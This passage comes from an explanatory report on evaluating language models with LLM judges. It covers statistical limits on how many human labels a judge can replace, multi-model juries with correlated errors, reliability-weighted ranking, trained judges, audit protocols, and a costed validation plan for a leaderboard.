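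In the example, the judge makes 200 labels about as informative as 280. There is a general limit on this gain. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This holds for every unbiased method that works with yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, if it doesn't model how the judge behaves on particular kinds of questions. Weighted prediction-powered inference reaches the limit when the number of judge verdicts is very large, so a cleverer formula of this type can't do better.

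The earlier limit, that a judge can save at most half of the labels, depends on the judge's ability relative to the model's. If the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2.

The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects five of the correct answers and accepts five of the wrong ones. The judge then agrees with the true label on 90 answers, but ρ² is about 0.2, so using it reduces the number of labels needed by only about a fifth. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree on 90, but using it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

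Without any human labels, a judge weaker than the models can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 10 more right. If the judge grades by its own answers, it marks A correct on the 80 shared answers and on the 15 questions that A and the judge both got wrong, for a score of 95. B is the better model but scores 90, from the same 80 answers and the 10 questions that B and the judge both got wrong.

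The factor-of-two result doesn't directly apply to most win rates. A typical leaderboard model might win 55% of comparisons, while the judge agrees with people on 80%, so the result's condition about ability isn't met. The general limit still applies. At a true win rate of 50% with equal error rates, 85% agreement gives a multiplier of 1.96 and 90% gives 2.8. In the paper's MT-Bench test with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six models.

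A judge can save more labels when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts also helped in the experiments, but the multiplier stayed below 2 for models as strong as the judge.

### Juries of different models

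A jury combines the verdicts of several judge models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea by comparing a jury of three cheap models with GPT-4. The judges checked answers to three sets of factual questions against a reference answer, and the jury decided by majority vote. The judges also ranked models on Arena-Hard, where the jury averaged its members' scores. The table shows kappa with human graders for the factual questions and rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with Chatbot Arena for the Arena-Hard rankings.

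| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Command R | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Jury of the three cheap models | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The jury beat GPT-4 in every test and cost seven to eight times less. But on the factual questions, the jury was hardly better than its best member, and most of its advantage came from GPT-4's poor performance. GPT-4 seems to have relied too much on its own knowledge instead of the reference. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

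The ranking result is better evidence for juries, since no single member came close to 0.78. With a jury, a team also doesn't need to know which judge is best, and any one member's self-preference has less effect on the result.

### Why more judges add so little

A majority vote works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

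Judges on a real jury share some errors and make others independently. Suppose one comparison in ten misleads every judge, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and better formatted. On the other nine, each judge errs independently one time in nine, so each is right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is then right 87% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the jury's accuracy above 90%, because they all get the misleading tenth wrong.

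A common way to express this is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the jury's n votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges counted as much as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

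*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, found a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge set-ups, which made them worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. The jury was still better than any of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges are worth 1.3 votes if they come from one family and 1.5 if they come from different families, so mixing families helps modestly.

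### Giving reliable judges more weight

A simple vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability term σ_k for each judge k. If a_i is the logarithm of answer i's strength, the probability that judge k prefers i to j is

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-a_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

If answer i leads answer j by 1 on this scale, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer i with a probability of 88%, and a judge with σ = 2 with a probability of 62%. The fitting procedure estimates all the strengths and σ values together, without human labels. Judges whose preferences fit one clear ranking get a small σ and more influence on the result than judges with a large σ, whose preferences are weak or form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

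The test used eight small open models as judges. On a benchmark of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 for plain averaging, 0.494 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the judges' probabilities, and 0.505 when the reliability terms were added. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, about the same as all eight combined. The method's benefit is therefore that users don't need to know which judge is best.

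The method can also treat a biased judge as reliable. If a judge always picks the longer answer, its choices never contradict each other, so it would get a small σ. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias shared by most of the judges can remain in the ranking, and that without human labels nobody can tell such a majority from a correct one. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

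### Combining several remedies

A cheaper option is to improve how a team uses one judge. In the comparison of nine strategies described earlier, Soumik got the best results from Combined Budget, in which the judge scores both answers on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), reasons step by step and then gives a verdict. It also includes an order swap.

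On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this strategy agreed with people 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549, and cost about $0.001 per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% for about $0.015. Each agreement figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the results support only the claim that the cheaper judge was about as good, not Soumik's conclusion that a mid-tier model can outperform frontier judges. The 71% can't be compared with the familiar 85% because the latter excludes ties.

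The table shows the improvements over a minimal prompt that had a p-value below 0.05.

| Judge and strategy | Gain in agreement | p-value | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | +11.5 points | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | +7.5 points | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | +7.3 points | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, order swap | +4.7 points | 0.004 | No |
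| Llama 3.3 70B, combined | +4.5 points | 0.011 | No |

The correction is necessary because 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce about one false positive on average. The Holm-Bonferroni method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The abstract's count of three gains that are significant after correction is right because the third p-value is well below its limit of 0.05/18, although one passage in the paper gives the count as two. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant gains.

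Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. An order swap alone can only turn a win or loss into a tie, so apart from random variation, the 4.7-point gain for Gemini Flash must come from comparisons that people also called ties. This gain is useful for a leaderboard that counts ties, but it doesn't make the judge better at picking a winner.

### Judges trained for the job

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages:

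1. It learned from examples that contained a rubric, an explanation and a verdict.
2. It learned to prefer sound verdicts to ones swayed by order, length or formatting.
3. It received a reward when its scores and its pairwise verdicts on the same answers agreed.

FairJudge agreed with human labels 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the same model before training and 72.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Leaving out any one stage lowered agreement by 1 to 3 points. In a fast mode without explanations, it judged 1,000 samples in 79 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

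The training was less successful at removing contradictions between FairJudge's scores and its pairwise verdicts, which agreed in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% before training. The 65.5% figure comes from a benchmark made by the same process as the training data, which probably favors FairJudge. None of the competing judges was a 2026 frontier model.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that trained judges are often smaller and less biased than prompted frontier models. But they argue that the standard tests leave out important practical questions, such as whether a judge trained on today's answers can still grade those of future models. A trained judge suits a team with many similar comparisons to make and a steady supply of human labels. It is a poor choice as a training reward without further checks, because fine-tuning made a judge more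 accurate but also easier to exploit in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Two sets of advice

Norman and colleagues turned their study of 21 judges into a five-step protocol for use before deployment:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the judge really answers again.
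4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge repeats itself more than 95% of the time, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the guidance as a three-part method for addressing bias and inconsistency. Google warns that judges may favor longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, miss incorrect or unsafe answers, and score related models too highly.

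Both sets of advice cover order and inconsistency, but they disagree about length. Google lists length as a bias to watch for, while Norman and colleagues recommend giving it less attention. Google's position is safer because the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues report don't rule out a length bias. Google also covers formatting and related models, which the five steps leave out. The five steps are more precise about what to measure, although the order flip rate would be a better test than their position-bias index.

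Because the protocol relies on public benchmarks, a judge could pass all five steps and still be wrong about a particular team's models. Fiedler recommends that every report state whether the scores are corrected, how many labels the correction used, whether all the models share those labels, and the value of J for each model. If J is low or differs between models, the report should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the formula that gives the most favorable result.

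### A validation plan for one leaderboard

Suppose a company wants to rank eight models that answer customers' questions. It compares each model with the same reference model on 1,000 of those questions, chosen at random. The margins below apply to a judge about as accurate as the one in the running example.

1. **Choose the judge.** Test three candidates from families that aren't on the leaderboard. People label 200 pilot comparisons, which is enough to reject a poor judge but not to rank three good ones. Use a jury only if it clearly beats the best candidate. Then fix the prompt and the model version, and don't reuse these labels.
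2. **Swap every order.** Eight models, 1,000 questions and two orders make 16,000 calls. The company records ties from conflicting verdicts separately from ties in both orders.
3. **Repeat a sample.** Run 200 of the comparisons three more times in each order, which adds 1,200 calls. If the repeat flip rate is below about 5%, one run is enough for the rest.
4. **Collect human labels for every model.** People label 200 random comparisons per model, or 1,600 in total, without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts. The answers appear in random order. A second person labels 200 of these comparisons, to show how often people disagree.
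5. **Correct each win rate separately.** Weighted prediction-powered inference gives each model a margin of about 6 points. It also works when a tie counts as half a win, because it needs only averages.
6. **Settle the top place directly.** The difference between two models has a margin of about 8 points, which is too wide for a close race. The judge therefore compares the top two with each other on 1,000 new questions, in both orders, and people label 400 of these comparisons. The margin for this win rate is about 4 points. If 50% is still within it, the two models share first place.

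The plan needs about 19,000 judge calls and 2,400 human labels. The calls would cost about $10 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $145 with Claude Sonnet 4, at the prices in Soumik's study. The labels would cost about $720 at the crowd-worker price in AlpacaEval's documentation, and expert labels would cost far more. Spending less on judge calls would therefore save little.

The company should publish the judge's exact version, the prompt, the reference model and how it chose the questions. For each model, the table should show the judge's raw win rate, the corrected win rate with its margin, and the judge's win rate minus the human win rate on the 200 labeled comparisons. If this difference is +10 for one model and −5 for another, readers can see that the judge favors the first model. The company should also report the order flip rate, the repeat flip rate, both kinds of tie and the agreement between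 people.

Providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, so the company should rerun the judge on the 1,600 labeled comparisons before adding a new model to the leaderboard. This requires no new human work. If the verdicts have changed by more than the repeat flip rate can explain, the old and new scores should not appear in the same table.
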